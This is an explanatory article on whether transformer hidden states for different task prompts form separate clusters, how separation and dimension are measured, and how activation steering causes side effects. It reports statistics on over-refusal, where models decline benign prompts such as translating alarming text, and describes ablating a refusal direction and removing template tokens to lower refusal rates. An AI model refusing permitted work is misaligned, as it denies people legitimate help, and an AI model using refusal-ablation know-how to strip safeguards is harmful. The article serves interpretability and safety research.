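# Task clusters and the dimension of benign representations in transformer hidden states

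## Hidden states, tasks and benign prompts

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists through a stack of layers, and predicts the next word from the result. When researchers record the intermediate lists for prompts that ask for different tasks, such as translating a sentence or judging whether a review is positive, the recordings tend to fall into separate groups. This matters when changing one behaviour of a model by editing its internal numbers while it runs, because an edit aimed at some prompts can disturb others. Most of the measurements come from open-weight models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters, which anyone can download. It is unclear how far the results apply to the much larger commercial systems.

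### From a prompt to vectors

A model's tokenizer first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a vector of d numbers and passes the vectors through its layers. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward component then transforms each token's vector separately. Both compute an update and add it to the vector that was already there. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the rule for one token as a sum:

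state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ − 1 + attention update + feed-forward update

The vector on the left is the token's hidden state at layer ℓ. Researchers also call it an activation, and they call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per possible next token, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026).

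The main model in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) is LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and a hidden dimension d of 4,096. A 20-token prompt therefore produces 640 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

A single coordinate of a hidden state rarely means anything alone. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the whole space, and the model's weight matrices to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore work with directions (combinations of all d coordinates) and subspaces (sets of directions). Different layers can store information in different subspaces, and what a layer adds stays in place unless a later layer removes it.

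### Why most studies read the last token

Researchers who compare prompts usually want one vector per prompt at a given layer, and most use the hidden state of the last token. Tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so only the last token's state can contain information from the whole input. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) gives this reason for the choice. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which covers both reading concepts from hidden states and controlling them, adds that this position comes immediately before the model's prediction.

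The convention does not specify which token counts as last. A chat model wraps the user's message in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the message. Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the message with the last token of the template in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each position, they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered, then checked which average was closer to the hidden states of requests the model handled wrongly. Harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful average at the end of the message, but closer to the harmless average at the end of the template. So the earlier position mostly reflects whether a request is harmful, and the later one whether the model is about to refuse. Two studies that report "last-token" results may therefore be measuring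 different properties. Removing the template tokens after the message also reduced the share of harmful instructions that Llama-3-Instruct-8B refused, from 96.0% to 58.9% on one set.

The main alternative is to average over all or some of the tokens. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared 19 such rules on 17 concepts in three models. Each was tested with a linear probe, a linear classifier that reads a label off hidden states. The score was AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. The best rule had a mean score of 0.780, and the last token had 0.764. On concepts of middling difficulty, the gap widened to between 0.042 and 0.113. However, most of those texts were passages of 300 to 500 tokens, where a concept can be spread over many sentences, so the result may not apply to short instructions. *Rhetorical Questions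 in LLM Representations* (2026) found no gain from averaging with linear probes. The last token looks like a sound default for short task prompts, though it does somewhat worse on long texts.

### Centroids, covariance and projection

A handful of tools from linear algebra describe a cloud of hidden states.

The **centroid** of a group of prompts is the mean of their hidden states. It gives the group's location but not its size or shape.

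The **difference in means** is the vector from one group's centroid to another's. If μ₁ is the centroid of the prompts a model refuses and μ₀ is the centroid of the prompts it answers, then μ₁ − μ₀ is the usual estimate of a "refusal direction". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes it this way, taking all hidden states at one fixed token position.

The **covariance** matrix Σ describes how a group spreads around its centroid. For any unit vector u, uᵀΣu is the group's variance along u. Some methods use an uncentred version, which does not subtract the centroid. A group far from the origin then has a large value along the direction of its centroid, even if its members hardly differ.

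**Principal components** are perpendicular directions ranked by variance. The group varies most along the first, and each later component captures the most remaining variance. They are the eigenvectors of Σ, and each eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of variance that its component explains. Two-dimensional plots of hidden states usually show only the first two components, so clouds that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the full 4,096 dimensions.

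**Projection** splits a hidden state h into a part inside a subspace and a part perpendicular to it. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the inside part is UUᵀh and the perpendicular part is h − UUᵀh. Their squared lengths add up to that of h, so we can measure what share of h's squared length lies inside the subspace.

### Benign prompts and two kinds of refusal

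Much of this research began because chat models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse some safe ones. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, found that one version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%.

Those prompts are single questions, but applications often put text inside a **task frame**, an instruction such as "Translate the following sentence into Hindi". In *SafeConstellations*, Maskey, Yadav and colleagues (2025) built 1,047 prompts by putting safe and harmful texts into five such frames. One is a request to translate "How can I kill a Python process?", a programmer's question about stopping a program, into Spanish.

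A **benign prompt** is one that the model should answer, even if it contains alarming text. "Analyse the sentiment of: 'How to kill a person?'" is benign because the correct answer, "negative", doesn't help anyone commit a crime. Refusing a benign prompt is an **over-refusal**. A **harmful-refusal** is the correct refusal of a harmful request, such as a request for a guide to hacking into a government database.

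The frame does not always determine whether a prompt is benign. Both studies by Maskey's group leave rephrasing off their list of benign tasks, because rewriting a call to bomb civilians to sound more persuasive is harmful. *SafeConstellations* also treats jailbreak prompts, designed to get around a model's safety training, as prompts to refuse in any frame. Whether a refusal counts as an error therefore depends partly on which prompts the researchers classed as benign.

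Over-refusal varies considerably with the frame. In an extended set of twelve frames, Maskey and colleagues counted over-refusals on 18 of 49 benign translation prompts and 13 of 47 sentiment prompts, but on only 3 of 186 prompts that asked the model to label parts of speech. The counts for the first two frames are small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. It suggests that both the instruction and the alarming text affect whether a model refuses, which is a reason to look for the task in the hidden states.

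### Steering and its side effects

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by changing its hidden states while it runs, with the weights left as they are. The simplest form adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α, at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

If v is the refusal direction, a positive α pushes the model towards refusing. A related edit, ablation, removes a direction from h. If r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, ablation replaces h with h − (h·r)r, the projection of h onto the subspace perpendicular to r.

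Three properties of this procedure let an edit made for one behaviour alter others. First, the plain method adds the same vector to every prompt. For example, a model steered towards refusal may decline to say who created Superman (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaSteer*).

Another lies in how later layers use the hidden state. A later component takes its input by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix W (leaving aside a rescaling step). After the edit it receives W(h + αv), which equals Wh + αWv. The edit therefore changes the input to every component for which Wv is not zero, whatever that component's function. Components with unrelated functions are likely to share directions, because the residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that use it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that in a 50-layer model, the layers before the midpoint contain about 100 times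 as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

The third concerns how researchers obtain v. A difference in means captures everything that differs on average between two groups of prompts. If most of the refused prompts were translations and most of the answered ones were sentiment questions, the vector would contain the difference between the tasks as well as the difference between refusing and answering. Adding it would push hidden states from one task towards the other.

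Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how common side effects are in three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Of 67 behaviours, they steered each one that responded to steering, and had another language model score the outputs for all 67 on a four-point scale. Steering each behaviour significantly shifted about 22 to 33 others. The median significant shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions moved scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects come from the particular directions rather than from editing as such. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, similarly found that each of five steering methods changed safety-related behaviours other than its target.

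Ong and colleagues found that the angle between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in such effects. The angle is the same whichever direction is used for steering, so it cannot capture asymmetric effects. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosure made it less thorough. A small overlap with the refusal direction was not evidence that an edit would leave refusal unchanged.

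The best direction for detecting a property can differ from the best direction for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The directions ranged from the difference in means to a covariance-corrected version, which gives less weight to directions along which each group varies widely. They compared the directions when each changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was either the plain difference in means or closer to it than the best direction for detection. A probe's accuracy in reading a task or a refusal from a hidden state is therefore weak evidence that an edit along the same direction will work. Sadeghi and Becker caution that directions that disturb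 neutral text equally may not disturb a particular task equally.

### A four-dimensional example

Because 4,096 dimensions are impossible to picture, the later sections use an invented model whose hidden states have four. Its benign sample (the benign prompts a researcher has collected) contains two translation prompts and two sentiment prompts. Two other prompts are outside the sample.

| Prompt | Hidden state | In the benign sample? |
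|---|---|---|
| Translation, first | (4, 1, 0, 0) | Yes |
| Translation, second | (4, −1, 0, 0) | Yes |
| Sentiment, first | (−4, 0, 1, 0) | Yes |
| Sentiment, second | (−4, 0, −1, 0) | Yes |
| Harmful request | (4, 1, 0, 3) | No |
| Arithmetic question | (3, 0, 0, 4) | No, although it is benign |

The harmful request differs from the first translation prompt only in the last coordinate. The arithmetic question is a prompt the model should answer but the researcher happened not to collect, and the same will be true of most prompts that users type into a real system. The example is simpler than any real model, where the relevant directions would not line up with the coordinate axes.

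The rest of the text covers whether the hidden states of different tasks separate in real models, how many dimensions they use, and what an engineer can edit without disturbing benign prompts, including ones nobody collected.

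## Whether prompts for different tasks form separate clusters

Whether two groups of hidden states count as separate depends on the measure. Researchers mostly use the silhouette score, the adjusted Rand index or the accuracy of a linear probe. These can give opposite results on the same data, so a claim that "tasks form clusters" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

### Measuring separation

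The silhouette score compares distances. For one hidden state, let a be its mean distance to the other members of its own group, and b its mean distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of a data set is the mean over all its hidden states. A value near 1 means that the groups are tight compared with the gaps between them. At 0, a hidden state is as far from its own group as from the next one, and below 0 it is closer to the other group.

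In the four-dimensional example, the first translation prompt is at (4, 1, 0, 0) and the second at (4, −1, 0, 0), so a = 2. The sentiment prompts are at (−4, 0, 1, 0) and (−4, 0, −1, 0). Each is √(8² + 1² + 1²) = √66 ≈ 8.12 from the first translation prompt, so b ≈ 8.12 and s = (8.12 − 2) / 8.12 ≈ 0.75. By symmetry, the other three prompts have the same score, so the whole sample does too.

For a silhouette score, the researcher supplies the groups by labelling each prompt with its task. The adjusted Rand index starts instead from an algorithm that sorts the hidden states without the labels, and measures how well the result matches them. A common choice is k-means, which places k centres, assigns each hidden state to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its members and repeats until nothing changes. The index then counts pairs of prompts. Let P be the number of pairs that share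 both a cluster and a task, and E the value of P to expect if the prompts fell into clusters of the same sizes at random. Let M be the average of two counts: the pairs that share a cluster and the pairs that share a task. Then

adjusted Rand index = (P − E) / (M − E)

The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. In the example, k-means with two clusters recovers the two tasks exactly. There are six pairs, P and M are both 2, and E is 2 × 2 / 6 ≈ 0.67, so the index is 1.

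A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the d coordinates for each task and picks the task with the largest sum. With two tasks, this amounts to a flat boundary with one task on each side. Accuracy is the share of prompts on the correct side, regardless of how far apart the prompts are. In the example, the rule "translation if the first coordinate is positive" classifies every prompt correctly.

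If the groups are stretched so that the translation prompts are at (1, 10, 0, 0) and (1, −10, 0, 0) and the sentiment prompts are at (−1, 10, 0, 0) and (−1, −10, 0, 0), the same rule still labels all four correctly. But each prompt is 20 from the other prompt for its task and, on average, only about 11 from the prompts for the other task, so the silhouette is negative. K-means groups the prompts by their second coordinate, so each cluster contains one prompt from each task.

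| Measure | Original example | Stretched example |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.75 | −0.45 |
| Adjusted Rand index (k-means, two clusters) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Accuracy of the rule on the first coordinate | 100% | 100% |

High dimension has a similar effect even when clusters have regular shapes. Take two spherical clouds in 4,096 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 along every coordinate. Two members of one cloud are typically √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90.5 apart. If the centroids are 45 apart, members of different clouds are about √(90.5² + 45²) ≈ 101 apart, and the silhouette is about 0.10. The boundary halfway between the centroids is more than 22 standard deviations from each of them, so a probe using it would almost never be wrong. Real clouds are far from spherical, but a low silhouette is poor evidence that a task is hard for a probe to identify. In the spherical example, a silhouette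 of 0.45 would require centroids about 1.5 times as far apart as two typical members of one cloud.

Probes have the opposite weakness of succeeding too easily. A probe has one weight for each of the d dimensions, so with fewer prompts than dimensions it can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, dropped two subject areas for this reason, because each had fewer than 4,000 texts and some of the models had more than 4,000 dimensions. Studies of task frames often have only a few hundred prompts, so only accuracy on prompts outside the training set is meaningful.

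A probe can also assign only the labels on its list of tasks. The rule above has two labels, translation and sentiment, and it labels the arithmetic question at (3, 0, 0, 4) a translation prompt.

Two-dimensional plots are the least reliable evidence. The benign sample in the example doesn't vary along the fourth coordinate, so a plot of its first two principal components leaves that coordinate out. In that plot, the harmful request at (4, 1, 0, 3) lands exactly on the first translation prompt, although they are 3 units apart. Saglam and colleagues left such plots out of their paper because standard techniques often distort the geometry.

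### Five task frames, then twelve

Maskey and colleagues started with five task frames: sentiment analysis, translation, rephrasing, answering a question from a supplied passage, and decrypting a cipher. They later added seven more, including labelling parts of speech, shuffling the words of a sentence and drafting a message, for a total of 3,725 prompts. They computed silhouette scores in the full hidden space and used two-dimensional plots only for illustration.

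The silhouette score between tasks peaked at 0.454 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (at layer 12 of 32), 0.551 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.445 in Gemma-3-4B-IT. It is unclear whether these scores are for the original five frames or the extended set of twelve, because the appendix mentions the extended set in its text and the original five in a caption. The original five seem more likely, because the LLaMA score matches the one in the main analysis, which used five frames. The evidence that the twelve frames form separate clusters is mainly a plot of two principal components.

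A silhouette of 0.45 roughly means that a prompt's average distance to its own group is 55% of its distance to the nearest other group. In the four-dimensional example, the figure is 25%. The tasks therefore form distinct but fairly loose groups. They are still much more distinct than refused and answered prompts within a task, for which the LLaMA silhouette never rose above 0.17.

The probe results look stronger. At each layer, Maskey and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe, which outputs a probability for each of the five tasks. Its accuracy was 80% at the first layer and 99% by layer 6, where the groups were not yet at their most compact. Always guessing the most common task would have scored about 30%.

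The tasks in the five-frame set differ in their texts as well as their instructions, which is a weakness. The sentiment and translation prompts drew on the same two sources, a set of ordinary instructions and the safe prompts of XSTest. The rephrasing prompts came from a benchmark of harmful requests, and the other two frames used custom material. One cipher prompt asks the model to decrypt "ZKROH EXW WKRXJK UHG ZLQH", and a probe could distinguish that string from an English sentence even without the instruction. Part of the separation between tasks must therefore come from differences in the kind of text. Comparing only sentiment with translation would avoid most of this problem, but Maskey and colleagues don't report a silhouette for that pair alone.

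The extended set looks better in this respect. Six of its frames have 186 benign prompts each, and Maskey and colleagues describe putting the same texts into different frames. A silhouette score for those six frames would be more informative than the one for the original five.

### Topic and instruction

Saglam and colleagues measured how far the subject of a text alone separates hidden states. They ran abstracts of scientific papers from six fields (computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, quantitative biology and statistics) through 11 open models, from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Mistral model with 24 billion. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they fitted a support vector machine at every layer. This is a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both groups.

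Most pairs of tasks were perfectly separable, and separation improved towards the final layers. The usual exception was computer science and electrical engineering. Larger models in a family separated tasks better, though this may be partly because any labels are easier to separate in a space with more dimensions.

The separation did not depend on a few technical terms. Saglam and colleagues masked the words of the abstracts from rarest to most common, which removed specialist vocabulary first, and repeated the test on the final layers of two models. Computer science and electrical engineering became inseparable at a masking threshold of 10%, but the other pairs remained separable until 50 to 60%. Task prompts whose texts also differ in subject could therefore form clear clusters that have little to do with the task.

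Saglam and colleagues tested the effect of an instruction while keeping the topic constant. They took questions from three benchmarks and gave each one to instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama models twice, once alone and once with a sentence of about 15 tokens that told the model to think step by step. The hidden states for the two versions were linearly separable, more consistently than those for the scientific fields. Adding the difference between the two centroids to the last token's hidden state also made a model reason step by step without the added sentence. The researchers call this causal evidence preliminary.

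At the final layer, direct harmful requests were well separated from direct harmless ones, but harmful requests inside a fictional or hypothetical story overlapped with harmless requests in the same kind of story. The framing of a request can evidently affect its position about as much as the request itself.

Separability also varied by layer, which may reflect the model's design. In Gemma 2, layers that attend only to nearby tokens alternate with layers that attend to the whole prompt, and separability dipped at the local layers. Saglam and colleagues suspect that the attention pattern causes the dips but have not tested this by removing components. Even so, the dips are a reason to compare separability across all layers instead of relying on single values.

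The experiment separates task from topic, since an instruction moves hidden states even when the question stays the same. But every prompt in the "step by step" group contained the same sentence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prompts clustered because of what that sentence asked for or because of its wording.

### Worked examples and fine-tuning

In an earlier study, *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues found very clear clusters in prompts that shared a lot of text. They gave Llama and Mistral models 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge in 57 subjects. Their clustering algorithm searched for peaks in the density of hidden states, so they didn't have to choose the number of clusters beforehand.

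For Llama-3-8B, the adjusted Rand index between clusters and subjects stayed below 0.27 when the prompt contained only the question. When five worked examples preceded the question (few-shot prompting), the index reached 0.82, and the best match occurred within the first few layers. In 75 of the 77 clusters found at layer 4, more than 80% of the members came from a single subject.

Fine-tuning, which changes the weights by further training on questions and answers, had little effect on the early layers. In the second half of Llama-3-8B, it made the hidden states begin to group by answer letter, with an index of about 0.25, compared with less than 0.05 for few-shot prompting. The difference was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the index was about 0.45 after fine-tuning and 0.35 to 0.40 with few-shot prompting. So the same questions can fall into different groups depending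 on the prompt, the training and the layer, and results from an 8-billion-parameter model may not hold in a larger one.

Part of the jump from 0.27 to 0.82 probably occurs just because prompts on the same subject share text. The worked examples came from a pool with five per subject, and each question seems to have received the five from its own subject. If so, all the chemistry questions, for example, followed the same five chemistry examples. This shared text would produce tight clusters by subject in the first few layers, which is where Doimo and colleagues found them.

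### The objection from shared wording

The same doubt applies to task frames. Maskey and colleagues list one wording for each frame, and a single attention step can carry information about an instruction word such as "Translate" to the last token's hidden state. Prompts that share an instruction could therefore cluster even if the model represented nothing about the task beyond those words.

Maskey and colleagues accept this point for the early layers. They write that the probe's high accuracy there is expected, because all prompts for a task share an instruction template and the signal is present in the input tokens. They don't discuss whether this also explains the clusters at layer 12, and their data can't rule it out because each frame has only one wording.

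Differences in wording may not fully explain the groups. The words of the instruction are available from the start, yet the groups were most compact at layer 12, while the MMLU clusters with shared examples peaked around layer 3 or 4. The middle layers seem to do more with the instruction than pass its words along. This evidence is weak, because those layers might only amplify differences in wording and the two studies used different measures.

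### Many wordings for one task

A better test gives each task several wordings. Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, first did this with a model small enough to track throughout training. They built 50 artificial tasks, each a short list of rules that turn one symbol into another. The instructions were strings of symbols generated from templates called regular expressions. Most tasks had several templates, so instructions for the same task could look quite different. Many tasks also shared input symbols, so the model could not identify the task from the input.

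Wu and Varshney trained a six-layer transformer on these sequences from scratch. At intervals during training, they ran k-means on the hidden states of the input symbol, which is the last symbol before the answer. The match between clusters and tasks improved steadily, then levelled off at high values at about the point where the model's answers stopped improving. It was also better in higher layers. The input embeddings, which serve as a baseline because attention has not yet acted on them, hardly changed. The model had no task labels, so the grouping arose from learning to predict the right symbol.

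Wu and Varshney answer the wording objection most directly with what they call hard examples. They changed one word in some instructions to create new tasks with the same inputs but different outputs. The altered instructions mostly fell into different clusters from the originals. If the model had grouped prompts by overlap in wording, the two versions would have fallen into the same cluster.

The experiment's results are limited because the hard examples were in the training data, so the model had practised telling them apart, and the new instructions in the validation set came from templates it had already seen. The study shows that a transformer can learn to group prompts by task despite differences in wording when its training rewards doing so, but it does not establish whether large models trained on ordinary text do the same.

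Wu and Varshney tested whether prompts for different tasks form separate clusters in five open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. They took 16 simple word tasks, such as translating a word from French or giving the plural of a noun, and had ChatGPT produce 50 rewordings of each task description. K-means clusters matched the task labels with an adjusted Rand index between 0.70 and 0.87.

These numbers are weaker evidence against the wording objection than they seem, because the labels behind them are broad. Wu and Varshney merged the 16 tasks into three categories: translation, linguistic tasks and knowledge. When they used the 16 original task descriptions as labels, the index fell to between 0.29 and 0.49. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because they reported only the layer that was best for the three categories, and another layer might have separated the 16 descriptions better.

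Even the clustering into three categories may partly reflect the input words. The researchers read the hidden state at the input word, and the knowledge tasks used names of people and places while the linguistic tasks used ordinary English words. A model could separate many of those prompts by the input alone. Labels that combined the task description with the word pair gave an index of about 0.9 in the three LLaMA models, so the word has a large influence at that position. The same labels gave only 0.35 and 0.08 in the two GPT-J models.

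The scores may also be slightly high because Wu and Varshney sometimes applied t-SNE, which compresses data to a few dimensions while keeping near neighbours together, before running k-means. They did this when it improved the clustering. That is acceptable in a search for structure, but it makes the index a less useful measure of distances in the original space, which are the distances that matter for editing hidden states.

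### The same texts under different prompts

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, eliminated differences in the texts by using the same ones with different prompts. One of their sets has 1,920 short stories, 30 for every combination of eight emotions and eight topics. They gave each model every story twice, once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?", and recorded the last token's hidden state each time. They used three language models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and three vision-language models that answered questions about images.

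In the early layers, changing the question hardly moved the hidden states. The squared distance between the two versions was 0.0001 to 0.01 of the squared length, rising to between 0.1 and 1 by the last layers. Stories with the same emotion formed tighter groups when the model had to name the emotion than when it had to name the topic, and the silhouette for these groups rose with depth. This silhouette measures how texts group under one prompt, not how prompts group by task, so its values are not comparable with the 0.454 of Maskey and colleagues.

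Cheng and Kriegeskorte broke down this change by fitting a series of increasingly flexible maps from the hidden states under one question to those under the other, and testing each map on held-out texts. The simplest map, which adds the same vector to every hidden state, accounted for the largest share of the change. Much of the effect of a new question is therefore to shift all the texts' hidden states together, which is the kind of movement that would put two tasks into separate clusters.

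Shifting a cloud of hidden states leaves all distances within it unchanged, so a shift alone cannot explain why stories regrouped by emotion. Reproducing the regrouping required an affine map, which can also stretch the cloud and mix its coordinates. The cloud's shape therefore depends on the task, as does its position.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested whether these maps affect a model's output. They gave a vision-language model a photograph and the question "What is 2+2?", then shifted the last token's hidden state at layer 22 by the average difference between the hidden states for that question and for "How many people are in this image?". The shift changed the answer from "4" to "two" for six of the seven photographs they list, including some for which the hidden state from the real counting question led to 0, five or 10. Shifting alone was enough to change the kind of answer, but maps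 that could also rotate the cloud gave the right count more often. Seven examples from one model are limited evidence, but they suggest that the position of a task's cloud affects the output and does not only reflect the prompt's words.

In the same study, Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested rewording directly. They wrote three paraphrases of the emotion question, fitted the maps on a paraphrase, and checked how well the maps predicted the hidden states under the original wording. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these maps did nearly as well as maps fitted on the original question at every depth except the earliest layers. In a vision-language model, where the question was about artistic style, they came close only in the deeper layers.

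Both results fit Maskey and colleagues' concession that wording matters in early layers, but they are evidence against extending the objection to the middle layers. However, they come from three paraphrases of one question per model. If the paraphrases all kept the word "emotion", shared vocabulary could still explain part of the agreement.

Shared wording probably accounts for most of what a probe detects in the first layers, but only part of the clustering in later layers. It is unknown whether the silhouette score would stay near 0.45 if the wording changed, because Maskey and colleagues did not vary the wording, and the studies that varied it measured something else.

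### A control that would settle the question

In the missing experiment, a researcher would write perhaps 20 instructions for each task, with as little vocabulary in common as possible, and combine every instruction with the same set of texts. For translation, one instruction might be "Translate the following sentence into Hindi" and another "How would someone in Delhi put this?" The researcher would train the probe on 15 of the wordings and test it on the other five. Accuracy would stay high, at least from some layer onwards, if the hidden states represent the task, but would fall towards chance if the probe had learned words.

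Some vocabulary will always overlap between the training and test prompts, so the probe should be compared with a classifier that uses only which words occur in each prompt, trained and tested on the same split. The margin by which the probe beats this baseline is the evidence for a task representation. Prompts whose words suggest the wrong task would make the comparison more informative. For example, "This sentence comes from a translated novel. Is its tone positive or negative?" contains the vocabulary of translation but asks for sentiment. If the model represents the task, the hidden state for this prompt should fall among those for the sentiment prompts.

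The silhouette needs a matching change. For each prompt, *a* should be the mean distance to prompts that word the same task's instruction differently. A positive score for a translation prompt would then mean that it is closer, on average, to differently worded translation prompts than to prompts for another task. In the usual version, prompts with identical instructions lower *a* and raise the score whether or not the hidden states encode the task.

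Whether clusters come from the wording or the task matters more for some uses than others. Many applications insert text into one fixed template that the developer controls. In that case, clusters based on wording are as useful as clusters based on the task, because every future prompt will have the same wording. In an open chat, people ask for translations in many different ways. A probe or centroid built from a single template might miss many of the prompts it was meant for, and an edit that depends on it would then fail to apply or would apply to the wrong task.

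## Counting the linear dimensions of a task

The hidden states for a task spread out around their centroid, and anyone who wants to edit them needs to know how many directions that spread takes up. Common measures differ in how they count directions with little variance, so they give values between 1 and 3 for the four benign prompts in the four-dimensional example. These measures all count straight directions, whereas estimates based on the distances between neighbouring hidden states allow for curved surfaces.

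### Four measures on the same prompts

Each measure starts from the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d of the covariance matrix. Let pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλⱼ be component i's share of the variance. Then

rank = the number of eigenvalues above zero

n₈₀ = the smallest k for which p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k ≥ 0.8

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The expression −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the shares, which is larger when the components share the variance more evenly.

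The centroid of the benign sample is the origin. The first coordinate is 4 or −4 for every prompt, so its variance is 16. The second is 1 or −1 for the translation prompts and 0 for the sentiment prompts, which gives a variance of 0.5. The third also has a variance of 0.5, and the fourth is always zero. The covariance matrix is therefore diag(16, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and the shares are 94.1%, 2.9%, 2.9% and 0%. The four measures come to:

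- rank: 3
- n₈₀: 1, because the first component alone exceeds 80%
- participation ratio: 17² / (16² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 289 / 256.5 ≈ 1.13
- effective rank: exp(0.264) ≈ 1.30

The rank shows whether the sample leaves any direction unused. It is the right count for an edit that must leave every sampled prompt exactly as it was. In the example, such an edit must avoid three directions and can use one. But the rank counts a direction with a variance of 0.000001 the same as one with a variance of 16, and in real recordings, noise gives almost every direction some variance. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024), a review of tests for a type of recurrent network, describes the usual remedy of treating singular values below some percentage of the largest as zero. Singular values of centred data are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so the two smaller ones in the example are about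 18% of the largest. The rank is therefore 3 with a 1% cut-off and 1 with a 20% cut-off.

n₈₀ is the number of components needed to reproduce most of the variation, which makes it useful for compression. The 80% is a convention, and other thresholds give other answers: the example needs one component for 90% of the variance, two for 95% and three for 99%.

The participation ratio needs no threshold. It is the number of equally strong directions that would concentrate the variance to the same degree, so it equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that one more tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio, which can never exceed the rank. They also cite earlier work showing that a number of components equal to the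 participation ratio typically explains 70 to 80% of the variance.

The effective rank has a similar interpretation but gives small components more weight. It belongs to the same family as the rank and the participation ratio, the Hill numbers:

(Σ pᵢˢ)^(1/(1−s))

Setting s to 0 and summing over the non-zero shares gives the rank, letting s approach 1 gives the effective rank, and setting s to 2 gives the participation ratio. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) notes that smaller values of s give more weight to small singular values. This is why the example's results fall from 3 to 1.30 to 1.13 as s rises. The participation ratio is never larger than the effective rank, and *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the two are equal when all non-zero eigenvalues are the same.

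Published effective ranks are hard to compare because papers use two conventions for computing the shares. *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) computes them from squared singular values, which is equivalent to using the eigenvalues as above. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* uses the singular values without squaring them, which makes the shares more even and would raise the example's effective rank from 1.30 to 2.13.

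### What pooling tasks does to the count

Three of the four measures give the example a dimension close to 1 because most of the variance comes from the gap between the two centroids, at (4, 0, 0, 0) and (−4, 0, 0, 0). We can therefore learn little about translation or sentiment from these values. For two groups of equal size whose centroids are a distance D apart, the gap contributes a variance of (D/2)², which is 16 here. Doubling the gap would raise this to 64 and lower the participation ratio to 1.03 without any change within either task.

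Subtracting each task's centroid from its hidden states leaves only the variation within each task. The hidden states become (0, ±1, 0, 0) for the translation prompts and (0, 0, ±1, 0) for the sentiment prompts. The covariance matrix is then diag(0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and the participation ratio rises from 1.13 to 2.

| Measure | Both tasks pooled | Task means removed | Translation only |
|---|---|---|---|
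| Rank | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| n₈₀ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 1.13 | 2 | 1 |
| Effective rank | 1.30 | 2 | 1 |

If two tasks each vary along one direction and those directions differ, the tasks together span two dimensions. Subtracting each task's mean from its hidden states therefore gives the dimension of the variation within all the tasks combined, which can be larger than that of any single task. Finding the dimension of one task requires measuring that task alone.

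With K tasks, the differences between centroids add at most K − 1 directions. The centroids' deviations from the overall mean, weighted by group size, sum to zero, so any one can be computed from the others. Five task frames therefore add at most four directions, and twelve add at most eleven.

When the gaps between task centroids are large, a pooled participation ratio can mostly reflect the number of tasks. Suppose five equally large tasks have centroids at equal distances from one another, which produces four directions with a variance of 2.5 each. Within every task, the hidden states also vary along the same 100 other directions, with a variance of 0.01 along each. The pooled participation ratio is 11² / (4 × 2.5² + 100 × 0.01²) ≈ 4.8, while each task on its own has a participation ratio of 100. Using seven tasks instead of five would change the pooled ratio.

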